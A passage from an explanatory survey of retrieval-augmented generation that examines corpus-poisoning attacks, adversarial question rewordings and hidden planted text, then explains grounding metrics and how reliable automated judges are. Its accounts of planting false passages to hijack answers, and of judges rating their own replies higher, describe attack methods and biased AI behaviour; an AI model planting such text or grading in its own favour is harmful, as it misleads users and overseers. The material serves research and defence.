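A second attack gave a similar result. Its planted passages targeted the graph and made false claims about where a rule applied, without repeating the question. In the first of these runs without a defence, 91 of 216 answers were correct, 34 gave the planted value and none was a refusal, which leaves 91 other wrong answers. A model could have repeated the false claim about where the rule applied without stating the planted number, so the other wrong answers may include repetition as well as invention.

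Citations don't settle the matter either. He checked answers with a model that tests for entailment, meaning whether the cited text, if true, would make the answer true. When no filter had removed the planted documents, 115 wrong answers passed this test, and 110 of them cited a planted passage. That is not strong evidence of repetition, because nearly every answer to a poisoned question in the runs without a defence cited one, right or wrong. Passing the test is more informative, since it means these errors had some support in the cited text. But most answers did not pass, and little can be inferred about them from this result.

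To find out how much the model invented, someone would have to compare each remaining wrong answer with every passage in its context, planted or genuine, and do the same for the wrong answers from the clean corpus.

### Repeating a falsehood alongside the truth

Scoring by values can miss repetition altogether. He also planted three fake notices, each announcing that a 2026 amendment had changed a rule. The system answered the relevant question six times for each notice, three times on each of two corpora. All 18 answers repeated the false value and said that the amendment had replaced the original rule.

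None of the 18 answers counted as a successful attack, because each contained the correct value. A typical answer gave a stair width of 800 mm from the 2019 edition and then said the amendment had raised it to 900 mm. Many of these answers counted as correct under the marking scheme, although a builder who relied on one would use the wrong figure.

Three cases are too few to establish a rate, but they show that a model can repeat the planted claim every time and still have an attack success rate of zero. Dahal and Xiong found the reverse problem with substring matching, which counted warnings about a false claim as hijacks.

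### When abstentions make a defence look good

A low ASR can also mean that the system has stopped answering. He tested several defences against the graph attack on 72 poisoned and 78 unpoisoned questions. One defence filtered out text from documents not on an approved list. Another checked the finished answer and withheld it unless the cited text entailed every sentence.

| Defence | ASR | Refused (poisoned questions) | Correct (poisoned questions) | Correct (unpoisoned questions) |
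|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Approved-document filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Answer checker | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Both | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |

Using both defences gave a perfect ASR but left the system nearly useless, because the checker withheld most of the right answers and almost never replaced a wrong answer with a right one. In these runs, it never found a contradiction between an answer and its sources. It withheld answers because it could not confirm them. This was partly because LightRAG cited whole files, so the checker had to compare each sentence with a lot of unrelated text.

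The filter did much better, but it did not judge whether a document was true. It also did not cover the graph descriptions that LightRAG writes when it first processes a document, so some planted claims still reached the model. With the filter alone, five attacks still succeeded, and none of the resulting answers cited a planted passage. Wherever planted text reached the model, an operator who looked only at the attack success rate would have preferred the system that refused three in four questions.

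### Attacks described as causing hallucination

In the experiments above, the attacker wanted a particular false answer. Some researchers instead say they aim to make the system hallucinate, but their tests often measure something other than fabrication, so the results are often not direct evidence that poisoned sources cause it.

Hu and colleagues, whose planted texts withstood chunking and rewording, also trained a version of their attack for what they call hallucination induction. The attacker names an answer for the system to avoid, and any other reply counts as a success. Training rewarded planted texts when the system's reply shared little wording with that answer, whether or not the reply contained anything new.

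They tested it on questions from RAGTruth, using the same two small models from 2024 and 2025. The hallucination rate rose from 6% to 98% for Qwen3-8B and from 2% to 95% for Llama-3-8B. A reply counted as a hallucination if it lacked the original correct answer and a detector called LettuceDetect flagged part of it as unsupported.

The meaning of these rates depends on which passages the detector compared the reply with. Hu and colleagues do not specify whether they used only the clean passages or the full context, including the planted text. For the Harwick Bridge, an accurate detector would give the following results.

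| Reply | Detector sees only the clean passages | Detector sees the planted passage too |
|---|---|---|
| "1938", copied from the planted passage | Hallucination | Not a hallucination |
| "1941", which no passage gives | Hallucination | Hallucination |

We can't tell from the 98% score whether poisoning makes models invent things or only repeat them until the researchers say which context they gave the detector. If it was given the full context, including the planted text, the score is strong evidence that poisoning makes models produce unsupported statements. If it was given only the clean passages, a model that just copied the planted text could also score 98%.

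Their own example fits repetition at least as well as invention. When a user asks how to fold a quilt, the system gives instructions without the planted text and an irrelevant reply with it. The attack clearly ruined the answer, but the planted text in these tests was a confident false statement, and a model that repeated it would give this sort of irrelevant reply.

Hu and colleagues also suggest using planted text to protect web pages from unauthorised scraping. They hid such text from human visitors on the homepage of a fictitious academic. A system that could answer 40 questions from the unprotected page could answer only two of them from the protected one. This test again measures the loss of correct answers but not what replaced them.

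*CtrlRAG* (Sui, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "hallucination amplification" for an attack that tries to make the model give a fixed wrong answer. It reports the usual attack success rate, the share of questions on which the model gives that answer. With five planted documents per question, the rate for GPT-4o was 90% on MS-MARCO and 76% on Natural Questions. For Claude 3.5, it was 88% on MS-MARCO and 48% on Natural Questions. Both models date from 2024.

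These are high rates of repetition. A model that invented a different answer in response to the planted documents would lower the score, so the results provide no evidence that the attack amplifies fabrication. The name makes sense only under a definition like the one in *Hallucination-Free?*, which counts every incorrect answer as a hallucination.

### Changing the question and leaving the sources alone

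A model can also become less faithful to its context when the sources are unaltered. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, kept the context fixed and searched for rewordings of the question that preserved its meaning but made the model's reply less faithful. They used a judge model to check both the meaning of the question and the faithfulness of the reply.

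The table gives the share of originally faithful answers that became unfaithful under one of the paper's methods, which needs no access to the model's internals. All five models date from 2025.

| Model | Financial documents | General topics | Deliberately false texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 16.0% | 14.0% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 25.0% | 22.0% | 52.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 25.0% | 24.0% | 70.3% |
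| GPT-5-chat | 16.3% | 10.0% | 56.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 51.1% | 40.0% | 57.1% |

These are worst cases, because the method searches for a harmful wording. A user who happened to rephrase a question would cause fewer failures.

The last column should be read differently from the other two because its texts come from the FaithEval task in which an answer is scored as correct if it follows a false text. Some of the 70.3% for GPT-5-mini may therefore be factually correct answers given from memory.

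Fabrication was uncommon even among the failures. Sharma and colleagues had a language model label each failure by type, allowing several labels per failure. For the method in the table, 28.7% of failures involved faulty reasoning from the evidence, 22.7% involved an abstention or a hedge, and 10.7% involved unsupported or fabricated content. Across all their methods, the share of failures with such content ranged from 5.9% to 19.6%.

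GPT-5-mini became unfaithful on 25% of the financial questions it had first answered faithfully. If its failures had the average mix of types, about 3% of its answers to those questions would have contained unsupported or fabricated content. This estimate is rough because the labels cover all the models and question sets together, and GPT-5-mini's true figure could be quite different.

Some of the other methods searched specifically for wordings that would make the model say it could not answer. Abstentions made up as much as 56.4% of failures under those methods. A high "hallucination" rate in these tests can therefore include many replies in which the model asserted nothing false.

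### Honest sources with something missing

Models also give wrong answers when the sources are genuine but incomplete. He tested 20 questions whose answers depended on a real 2026 amendment to the fire safety rules. The system answered three correctly when the amendment was not in the corpus and 16 when it was. Neither corpus contained planted material. These counts don't distinguish wrong answers from refusals, so they show how much accuracy fell without the amendment but not how often the model invented an answer.

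A system can also answer wrongly when it has the right document. In one test, five questions concerned rules that would change 18 days later. On each of the two larger corpora, which included the coming changes, the system presented a future rule as current in one of the five answers. On the largest corpus, that answer cited the official booklet, which contained the rule, but was wrong because it left out the date the rule would take effect.

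Yigit-Sert's experiment also suggests this, since GPT-4o lost many correct answers even with unpoisoned passages. A wrong answer that appears under attack and doesn't match the attacker's target may therefore be unrelated to the planted text.

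## How is grounding scored?

Comparing thousands of answers with their contexts by hand takes too long, so researchers usually automate the comparison and report a grounding score. The common procedure is to split the answer into claims, check each claim against the context, and divide:

grounding score = (claims that the context supports) / (all claims in the answer)

Suppose a user asks for a short description of the Harwick Bridge, and the system replies: "The Harwick Bridge is a steel arch bridge that opened in 1932. It has two lanes, it cost £90,000 to build, and its designer was Edith Marlow." The answer contains five claims.

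| Claim | What the context contains | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| It is a steel arch bridge | The same description | Yes |
| It opened in 1932 | The same year | Yes |
| It has two lanes | The same number | Yes |
| It cost £90,000 | A cost of £80,000 | No |
| Edith Marlow designed it | Nothing about a designer | No |

The score is 3/5, or 0.6. The wrong cost contradicts the context and the designer's name doesn't appear in it, but both lower the score by the same amount. The score doesn't depend on whether the claims are true, so it would still be 0.6 if the passage and the answer both gave 1938.

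The formula leaves several choices open. If the software splits the first claim in two, "it is made of steel" and "it is an arch bridge", the same answer scores 4/6, or 0.67. The reply "I don't know" makes no claims about the bridge, so its score is zero divided by zero unless the researcher adds a rule for it. Researchers can also combine answers in more than one way. If one answer makes a single supported claim and another makes nine claims, three of them supported, the average of the two scores is 0.67, but the proportion of supported claims among all ten is 0.4.

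### Checking claims with a language model

*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model for both the splitting and the checking. The method, usually written RAGAS, needs only the question, the answer and the context. Because it doesn't need a correct answer for comparison, it is practical for a company testing a system on its own documents.

The model first receives the question and the answer, with an instruction to turn each sentence into one or more short statements. It then receives the context and the list of statements. For each statement it writes a brief explanation and then a verdict, yes or no, on whether the context supports it. If *S* is the set of statements and *V* is the set of those that got a yes, the score is

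F = |V| / |S|

Es and colleagues call this faithfulness. They used GPT-3.5, which newer models have since replaced, but the method works with any capable model. *ragR* (2026), a package for the R programming language, still includes a faithfulness score based on this method.

*Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), which extends such scores to images, audio and video, compares each statement with one document at a time rather than with the whole context, which would be too long for the model doing the checking. This can change the verdict. Suppose one passage says that the bridge opened a year after the town's railway station, and another says that the station opened in 1931. Only the two passages together support the claim that the bridge opened in 1932, so a checker that reads them separately should reject it, while one that reads the whole context can accept it.

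An answer can score 1.0 for faithfulness without being any use, for instance by describing the wrong bridge accurately. Es and colleagues therefore added two other scores. For answer relevance, a model reads the answer and writes *n* questions that it might be answering. An embedding model converts these and the user's real question *q* into vectors, and the score is their average similarity:

AR = (1/*n*) · Σᵢ sim(*q*, *q*ᵢ)

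To score context relevance, a model picks out the sentences in the context that help to answer the question. The score is the number of sentences picked divided by the total number in the context. A low score suggests that the retriever returned a lot of unrelated text. Neither context relevance nor answer relevance measures grounding, although dashboards and papers often show both alongside a grounding score.

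### Entailment classifiers

Checking every claim with a large language model is expensive. In an example from *MiniCheck* (2024), biographies of 110 to 150 words each contained 26 to 41 separate facts, so checking each fact against five documents took 130 to 205 comparisons per biography.

*MiniCheck* replaces the large model with a small classifier trained for this one task. The classifier receives a document *D* and a sentence *c* from the answer, and it outputs a number for how likely the document is to support the sentence. Anything above a threshold, normally 0.5, counts as supported. When there are several documents, the sentence passes if at least one of them supports it:

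support(*c*) = maxⱼ M(*D*ⱼ, *c*)

where M is 1 for a supported sentence and 0 for an unsupported one. The largest version has 770 million parameters and costs about 400 times less to run than GPT-4 did.

*MiniCheck* performs a form of entailment checking. Standard entailment models distinguish a claim that the text contradicts from one that it neither supports nor contradicts, but *MiniCheck* labels both "unsupported", so its output can't show whether an error was intrinsic or extrinsic.

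The classifier also skips the splitting step, because its developers found that checking whole sentences worked just as well. The Harwick answer then scores 0.5 instead of 0.6, because only one of its two sentences is supported. The second sentence fails because of the cost and the designer, even though its claim about the lanes is supported. That sentence also begins with "It", and the classifier checks each sentence on its own, so it may fail to identify what "It" refers to. Some systems rewrite such sentences before checking them.

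The hard part was finding training data, because few existing examples required a model to combine several facts from different places in a document. The developers had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 create such examples. One of their two methods starts from a claim and works as follows for the bridge example.

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim "The Harwick Bridge opened in 1932 and has two lanes" into its two facts.
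2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the date, these might be "The bridge opened a year after the station" and "The station opened in 1931."
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences. The document supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another version without one of the sentences, such as the one that dates the station. If a check confirms that the remaining information no longer supports the date, the new document becomes an example of an unsupported claim.

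The document without the station's date still supports the claim "The Harwick Bridge has two lanes". The developers paired the same document with claims it supports and claims it doesn't, to train the classifier to check every part of a sentence and not just whether the subject matches.

The other method starts from documents that people wrote. GPT-4 summarises a section in one sentence, and the developers then remove sentences from the section one at a time to see when it no longer supports the summary. The two methods produced about 14,000 examples. For two of the three classifiers, the developers added 21,000 difficult examples from an existing entailment dataset.

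### Span detectors

A span detector marks the exact words in an answer that lack support. Hu and colleagues used one called LettuceDetect to measure their "hallucination induction" attack. LettuceDetect reads the passages, the question and the answer as a single text and gives each token of the answer a probability of being unsupported. Neighbouring tokens with probabilities above a set threshold form a span. In the Harwick answer, an accurate detector would mark only "£90,000" and "Edith Marlow".

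LettuceDetect was trained to do this on RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which Niu and colleagues had annotators mark unsupported text. The responses came from three tasks: answering questions, summarising news, and describing businesses from structured data. The annotators used four labels, which separated contradictions from baseless additions and obvious cases from subtle ones. LettuceDetect reduces these to a yes-or-no label for each token, showing whether it lies inside a marked span.

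The detector therefore also learned the annotators' definition of hallucination, which includes unsupported details even when they are true. If the only passage gives 1938, the detector should flag an answer of "1932" that the model produced from memory, even if 1932 is correct.

Marked spans help a person check an answer by showing where to look. To turn them into a grounding score, a researcher also has to choose a measure, such as the share of the answer's words that are unmarked or the share of answers with no marks. LettuceDetect is also limited to reading about 8,000 tokens, which is enough for ten short passages but not for a long contract.

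### Judge models

Judge models are general-purpose language models that grade answers according to written instructions. RAGAS uses one in a fixed two-step procedure, but a judge can also grade a whole answer at once. Es and colleagues tried this as a baseline. They gave ChatGPT the context, the answer and a definition of faithfulness, and asked for a score from 0 to 10.

Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *Faithfulness metric fusion*, compared two ways of getting finer distinctions from a judge. One was to ask for a rating on a five-point scale. The other was to ask for a yes-or-no verdict and adjust it by the probability the judge assigned to its reply, so that a less probable yes scores lower. The second method requires access to the judge's probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

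The judge's instructions matter as much as the scale. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested seven sets of instructions on each of three judge models. The best set for two of them had the judge label each sentence of the answer: supported, unsupported, contradictory, or not in need of support. The last label covers greetings, opinions and questions. For a supported or contradictory sentence, the judge also had to quote the part of the document that justified the label. If it couldn't find straightforward evidence, it had to label the sentence unsupported.

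### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind (2024) launched FACTS Grounding in December 2024 as a public ranking of how well models stick to a document. According to Jacovi and colleagues, it has 1,719 test cases, half public and half kept private so that developers can't train on them all. Each case has a document, a user request, and an instruction to rely on the document alone. Human contributors wrote the requests, which call for long replies such as summaries, explanations and rewritten documents in fields like finance, law and medicine. The test excludes requests that need mathematics, creative writing or expert knowledge.

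The documents average 2,500 tokens but can be as long as 32,000, or very roughly 24,000 words of English. FACTS Grounding has no retriever, so it tests only what a model does with a text it is given.

Judge models grade each reply in two stages. The first stage removes replies that don't really answer the request, because a model could otherwise get a high score by writing very little. In one example, the user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model replies only that the company faced challenges. The document supports that reply, but the reply is useless to the user. In the original version, a reply failed this stage only if all three judges rejected it. Removing these replies lowered the models' scores by 1 to 5 percentage points.

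In the second stage, each judge decides whether the document and the request support everything in the reply that needs support. A single unsupported claim makes the whole reply count as inaccurate. With *N* replies and *J* judges, the model's score can be written as

score = (1/*J*) · Σⱼ (1/*N*) · Σᵢ eᵢ · gᵢⱼ

where eᵢ is 0 if reply *i* failed the first stage and 1 otherwise, and gᵢⱼ is 1 if judge *j* found the whole of reply *i* grounded. A reply that passes the first stage and convinces two judges out of three adds two thirds of a point to the total before the division by *N*.

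The Harwick answer, which scored 0.6 by counting claims, would get zero here. The difference is much larger for long replies. If every claim had a 95% chance of being grounded, independently of the others, replies with 20 claims each would average 0.95 when scored by claims, but only about 36% of them would be fully grounded. A FACTS score of 70% can therefore occur even when very few claims are unsupported.

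The original judges were three models from 2024: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jacovi and colleagues averaged their scores because language models tend to score their own writing higher. In their data, judges rated their own replies about three points higher than those of other models. The judges also differed in strictness, and GPT-4o gave all nine tested models their lowest marks. On the public cases, before unhelpful replies were removed, GPT-4o rated 76.0% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's replies as grounded, while Gemini 1.5 Pro rated 90.2% of them as grounded.

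Google DeepMind (2025) released version 2 in December 2025 as part of a larger set of factuality tests. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) report in *The FACTS Leaderboard* that the documents and requests stayed the same, but two newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, replaced the original three and received slightly revised instructions. The new instructions made GPT-5 stricter. It agreed with people on 73% of the replies they had marked as grounded, down from 93% with the old instructions.

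The table gives the version 2 grounding scores of seven models from 2025 and their scores on another test in the same set, in which models answer factual questions from memory. The grounding scores have margins of error of 2 to 3.3 points.

| Model | Grounding | Questions from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% |
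| Claude Opus 4.5 | 62.1% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | 43.2% |
| o3 | 36.2% | 57.1% |

Sticking to a source document is a different ability from knowing facts. OpenAI's o3 scored slightly higher than GPT-5 when answering from memory, but only about half as high on grounding. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest from memory, but lower than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on grounding.

The best model in the original ranking, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored 83.6%. The lower scores since then don't mean that models have become less faithful, because the two published rankings have no models in common and the change of judges and instructions alone could account for the gap. By 25 March 2026, the highest grounding score was 76.2%, for GPT-5.2, according to Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*. Doroshenko doesn't give the benchmark version, but it was presumably version 2.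 The score is only two points above the best from December, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Scoring the citations

Many RAG systems cite a source for each sentence, so a researcher can test whether the cited passage supports a claim, rather than whether anything in the context does. The usual measures, citation precision and citation recall, come from ALCE, a benchmark that Gao and colleagues published in 2023.

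In ALCE, a sentence has a citation recall of 1 if the passages it cites together entail it, and 0 if they don't or if it has no citations. Citation precision penalizes irrelevant citations. A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the sentence by itself and the other cited passages still support the sentence without it. If the cited passages together fail to support the sentence, none of its citations count as precise. All of these checks use an entailment model.

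Suppose an answer contains the sentence "The Harwick Bridge opened in 1932" and cites passages A and B. Passage A gives the opening date, and passage B describes a local bus service. Together they support the sentence, so its citation recall is 1. B adds no support, so citation precision is 1/2. If A instead gave the bridge's opening as a year after the station's, and B gave the station's opening as 1931, both passages would be necessary, and recall and precision would both be 1.

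These measures don't show whether the system cited the sources that it should have. Chaganti (2026), in *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, uses the same two names for measures that do. If *C* is the set of sources an answer cites and *G* is a list of the right sources, then

citation precision = |*C* ∩ *G*| / |*C*|  and  citation recall = |*C* ∩ *G*| / |*G*|

If the right sources on the Harwick Bridge are A and three others, the answer that cites A and the source on the bus service still has a precision of 1/2, but its recall is now 1/4 instead of 1. Anyone comparing citation recall between papers needs to know which definition each one uses.

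Chaganti then multiplies this kind of recall by a support score, following another 2026 paper, by Guan:

trustworthy coverage = (cited claims that their source supports / all cited claims) × citation recall

The product is high only if the answer's claims match their sources and the answer cites most of the right ones. Chaganti tested the measure on an open-weight model from 2025 with four billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. The model wrote 63 research summaries, each on the question behind a real machine learning paper. The right sources were those the paper cited, about 18 on average. In some runs the model received those sources directly, and in others it used whatever a retriever found. Chaganti also varied how much of each source the model could read.

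| Sources | Characters shown per source | Support | Citation recall | Trustworthy coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved | 400 | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.179 |
| Right sources supplied | 400 | 0.367 | 0.625 | 0.225 |
| Retrieved | 1,500 | 0.581 | 0.396 | 0.222 |
| Right sources supplied | 1,500 | 0.580 | 0.604 | 0.328 |

Trustworthy coverage is slightly below the product of the two averages in each row, probably because Chaganti multiplied the scores for each summary before averaging.

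With short extracts, the model's claims matched its sources more often when it used retrieved papers than when it was given the papers experts had cited. The retrieved papers scored lower on trustworthy coverage because the retriever missed more than half of the experts' papers, so judging the retriever by support alone would overrate it. Longer extracts raised support in both cases but hardly changed which sources the model cited.

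Chaganti also splits citation recall into the share of the right sources that the retriever found and the share of those that the model cited, which shows whether to fix the retriever or the model. The combined score gives less guidance because support of 0.9 with recall of 0.25 gives the same product as support of 0.45 with recall of 0.5.

The list of right sources is debatable, because a paper that supports a claim counts as a wrong source if the original researchers didn't cite it. The support score covers only sentences with citations, and between 51% and 64% of the model's sentences had none. ALCE would have given each of those sentences a recall of zero, but here they don't directly affect either factor.

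### What "faithfulness" and "grounding" refer to

Each of these methods compares an answer with a reference text, but they don't all use the same text. The table also includes two methods that use an answer key.

| Method | Reference text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RAGAS | The whole context | Share of claims with support |
| *MiniCheck* | Each document separately | A verdict on each sentence |
| LettuceDetect | The passages and the question | Unsupported spans in the answer |
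| FACTS Grounding | One supplied document and the user's request | Share of replies with full support |
| ALCE | The passages that a sentence cites | Citation precision and recall |
| Trustworthy coverage | The cited source, and a list of right sources | Support multiplied by recall |
| Malin and colleagues | The dataset's correct answer (for question answering) | A rating or an adjusted verdict |
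| Roig | The facts used to generate the documents | Share of questions answered correctly |

Some authors treat "faithfulness" and "groundedness" as synonyms. The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) lists them as one property. Malin and colleagues use "faithfulness" differently. For question answering, their human assessors compared each response with the dataset's correct answer, which they had to accept even if it was out of date. An answer that accurately repeated a planted passage would be unfaithful by this standard but faithful by that of RAGAS.

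Roig defines grounding and faithfulness differently in RIKER, the test of 33 models on synthetic business documents. Software creates a database of facts about imaginary companies, generates the documents from it, and marks the models' answers against it. Grounding is the share of correct answers to questions that a single document answers, such as what the rent is in a particular lease. Fabrication is the share of wrong answers to trick questions about people who don't exist or details that a document leaves out. The right answer to these is that the information is unknown or not applicable. Faithfulness is the share of correct answers to both kinds of question together.

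RIKER doesn't compare answers with the passages the model received. It doesn't need to, because the documents agree with the database by design and the companies are imaginary, so a model can't know the answers from training. If the collection contained a planted document, a model could repeat it accurately and still lose marks for grounding.

Roig's faithfulness figure can also hide large differences in fabrication. Two open-weight models from 2025, Qwen3-Next-80B and Qwen3-Coder-480B, both scored 86.0% for faithfulness when given about 32,000 tokens of documents. Qwen3-Next-80B scored higher on grounding (91.4% against 84.5%), but it gave a made-up or mistaken answer to 40.9% of the trick questions, compared with 6.8% for Qwen3-Coder-480B. Only about a sixth of the questions behind the faithfulness score are trick questions, so a slightly higher grounding score can offset a much higher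 rate of fabrication.

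## How far can the scores be trusted?

A grounding score is only as reliable as the scorer that checks the claims. Researchers measure a scorer's errors by comparing its results with human labels for the same answers. Recent scorers do clearly better than guessing, but they miss many unsupported statements and flag many supported ones.

Three rates describe how well a scorer catches unsupported statements:

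recall = (unsupported statements flagged) / (all unsupported statements)

false alarm rate = (supported statements flagged) / (all supported statements)

precision = (unsupported statements flagged) / (all statements flagged)

The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R* into one number, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both are high. Some papers treat a supported statement, rather than an unsupported one, as the positive case. Their "recall" is the share of supported statements that the scorer passes, so it can be high even if the scorer catches almost no unsupported ones.

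### Agreement with human labels

*Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tested many scorers on four sets of summaries that people had labelled. It reports balanced accuracy, which averages the percentage of supported summaries that a scorer passes and the percentage of unsupported summaries that it flags. Guessing would score 50%.

| Scorer | Average of four sets | FaithBench only |
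|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked to reason step by step | 77.4% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o with the FACTS Grounding instructions | 76.6% | 65.9% |
| A seven-billion-parameter version of *MiniCheck* | 73.5% | 55.7% |
| GPT-4o with the RAGAS instructions | 73.0% | 65.3% |
| HHEM-2.1, a small detector from the company Vectara | 67.1% | 66.7% |

The first row shows the best average any scorer achieved. FaithBench is the hardest of the four sets because it uses articles on which earlier detectors had often disagreed. It used GPT-4o and HHEM to choose those articles, which may have lowered the scores of both. But the test left out summaries whose unsupported details were true or debatable, and those are difficult to classify.

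The best result on FaithBench rose from 68.8% to 84.0% when the judge model, OpenAI's o3-mini, also received nine other human-annotated summaries of the same article. This method, called FaithJudge, works only for articles whose summaries people have already annotated.

The current judges for FACTS Grounding make similar errors. Cheng and colleagues compared their verdicts with human ratings of 320 replies. The counts below are calculated from the published rates, which imply that people rated 252 replies as fully grounded and 68 as not fully grounded.

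| Judge | Replies flagged | Flagged correctly | Ungrounded replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 115 | 46 | 22 of 68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75 | 33 | 35 of 68 |

GPT-5 agreed with people on 72% of the replies. A judge that approved every reply would have agreed with them on 79% while missing every ungrounded one, so accuracy alone is a poor measure of a judge when most replies are grounded.

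Human labels contain errors too. Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, re-examined 500 news summaries that earlier annotators had labelled consistent with their sources. A language model suggested possible errors, and the researchers checked them and confirmed errors in 128 of the summaries. A scorer that caught those errors would have been rated less accurate under the old labels.

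### True statements that are not in the source

With the corrected labels, Peisakhovsky and colleagues tested how well four large models from 2024 could locate ungrounded statements. Each model described the errors it found, and GPT-4o matched these descriptions to the human list. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with a precision of 0.66, a recall of 0.67 and an F1 of 0.67. About a third of the errors it reported were not real, and it missed about a third of the real ones.

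The researchers identify two main causes. One is that models flagged omissions as mistakes, even though they were prompted to check only what the summary stated. A summary that leaves out the cost of the Harwick Bridge may be incomplete, but the omission doesn't make any of its statements unsupported.

Models also passed statements that were true but absent from the source, the most common type of missed error for all four models. In one example, a summary correctly named the asteroid Ryugu when the article mentioned only "an asteroid". To test whether the models' own knowledge was responsible, annotators replaced such details with similar but false ones. The models then caught 88.1% of the replacements. They might have caught some of the original details on a second attempt, but that is unlikely to explain such a large change.

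FaithJudge had the same weakness. It passed 50 of 84 summaries whose unsupported details were true, compared with 74 of 396 whose errors the annotators considered more serious.

When a judge passes true statements that are missing from the context, the error matters more if the sources are poisoned, because the context then contradicts the judge's parametric knowledge. If the context contains only the planted passage, which gives 1938, the scorer should flag the correct answer, "1932", as ungrounded. A judge whose parametric knowledge includes 1932 may pass it, so the score would count resistance to the poison as support from the context. The same judge might wrongly flag "1938", which the passage supports. In both cases the score would partly measure whether the answer matches the judge's parametric knowledge.

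*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) provides some direct evidence that judges behave this way. It gave judges reference answers that conflicted with their prior knowledge and found that the judges often failed to grade by those answers. The experiment tested question answering with a supplied answer, which is a slightly different task from checking claims against passages.

*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) reports more reassuring results. It tested whether two judges, DeepSeek and Kimi, could tell if sentences generated from supplied data were factual or counterfactual, and neither could do so reliably. DeepSeek labelled 44.7% of the counterfactual sentences factual, and Kimi labelled 44.4% of the factual ones counterfactual. When a judge classed a sentence as counterfactual, it did not grade the sentence's faithfulness more harshly than people did.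 A judge's knowledge can bias its verdict only on facts it recognises, so the bias may be worst for well-known subjects.

### What a flag is worth

In a more recent test, *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) took real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs and altered some of them. The easy alterations substituted an unrelated case. The hard ones kept the case but changed the page, so the cited text was on the right subject but usually did not support the claim. Fourteen model configurations received each claim with its cited text and judged whether the citation was sound.

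In this study, recall is the share of altered citations that a model flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of original citations that it flags. All fourteen configurations caught at least 93% of the easy alterations. Recall on the hard ones ranged from 37% to 61% for court opinions and from 52% to 83% for briefs. The table shows four of the configurations.

| Model | Opinions: hard recall | Opinions: false alarms | Briefs: hard recall | Briefs: false alarms |
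|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 79.6% | 50.8% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 82.0% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 82.7% | 11.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 54.0% | 5.4% |

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the other three models from 2026, and newer models have since replaced them. Some of the misses may not be real errors, because a changed page can support the claim by chance. Legal analysts who checked a small sample agreed with the intended labels 84% to 88% of the time. But many misses were clear failures. In about two-thirds of the GPT-5 misses that Verma examined, the model asserted that the page expressly stated something it did not.

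The value of each flag depends on how common unsupported claims are, as well as on recall and the false-alarm rate. If 5% of 1,000 claims are unsupported, a detector with 82% recall and a 14% false-alarm rate would correctly flag 41 of the 50 unsupported claims and wrongly flag 133 of the 950 supported ones, so only about 24% of its flags would be correct.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
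| Unsupported | 41 | 9 | 50 |
| Supported | 133 | 817 | 950 |
| Total | 174 | 826 | 1,000 |

Only 41 of the 174 flags are right, or about 24%. In general, if π is the share of unsupported claims, *r* the recall and *f* the false alarm rate,

precision = π*r* / (π*r* + (1 − π)*f*)

Better recall would hardly help here. Even if a checker caught all 50 unsupported claims, only 27% of its flags would be right, because the 133 false alarms would remain. Claude Opus 4.6 had lower recall but far fewer false alarms on the briefs. At its rates, about 34% of the flags would be right, but the checker would miss 23 of the 50 unsupported claims.

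The checker is more useful for deciding which claims to keep than which to delete. About 1% of the claims it passes are unsupported, compared with 5% of all claims. A person could find most of the errors by reviewing the 174 flagged claims, but software that deleted them all would remove more than three supported claims for each unsupported one.

False alarms also distort the grounding score itself. The true score in this example is 0.95, but the checker would report about 0.83. For a second system with 10% unsupported claims, it would report 0.79 instead of 0.90. The true gap of five percentage points would shrink to 3.4, even if the checker's error rates are the same for both systems.

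Verma also tried stricter instructions, which told the models to verify that the cited page itself supported the claim. On the briefs, GPT-5.4's recall rose from 82% to 89%, but its false alarms rose from 14% to 21%. In the example above, the share of correct flags would fall to about 18%. Claude Opus 4.6 gained more. Its recall rose from 54% to 77%, and its false alarms rose from 5.4% to 7.1%.

### Scores that reward saying little

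Even with a perfect scorer, a score that divides supported claims by all claims doesn't measure what the answer leaves out. If the system makes one safe statement about the Harwick Bridge, it scores 1.0. If it adds nine useful facts and gets one of them wrong, it scores 0.9. A developer who optimises this score may end up with a system that says as little as possible.

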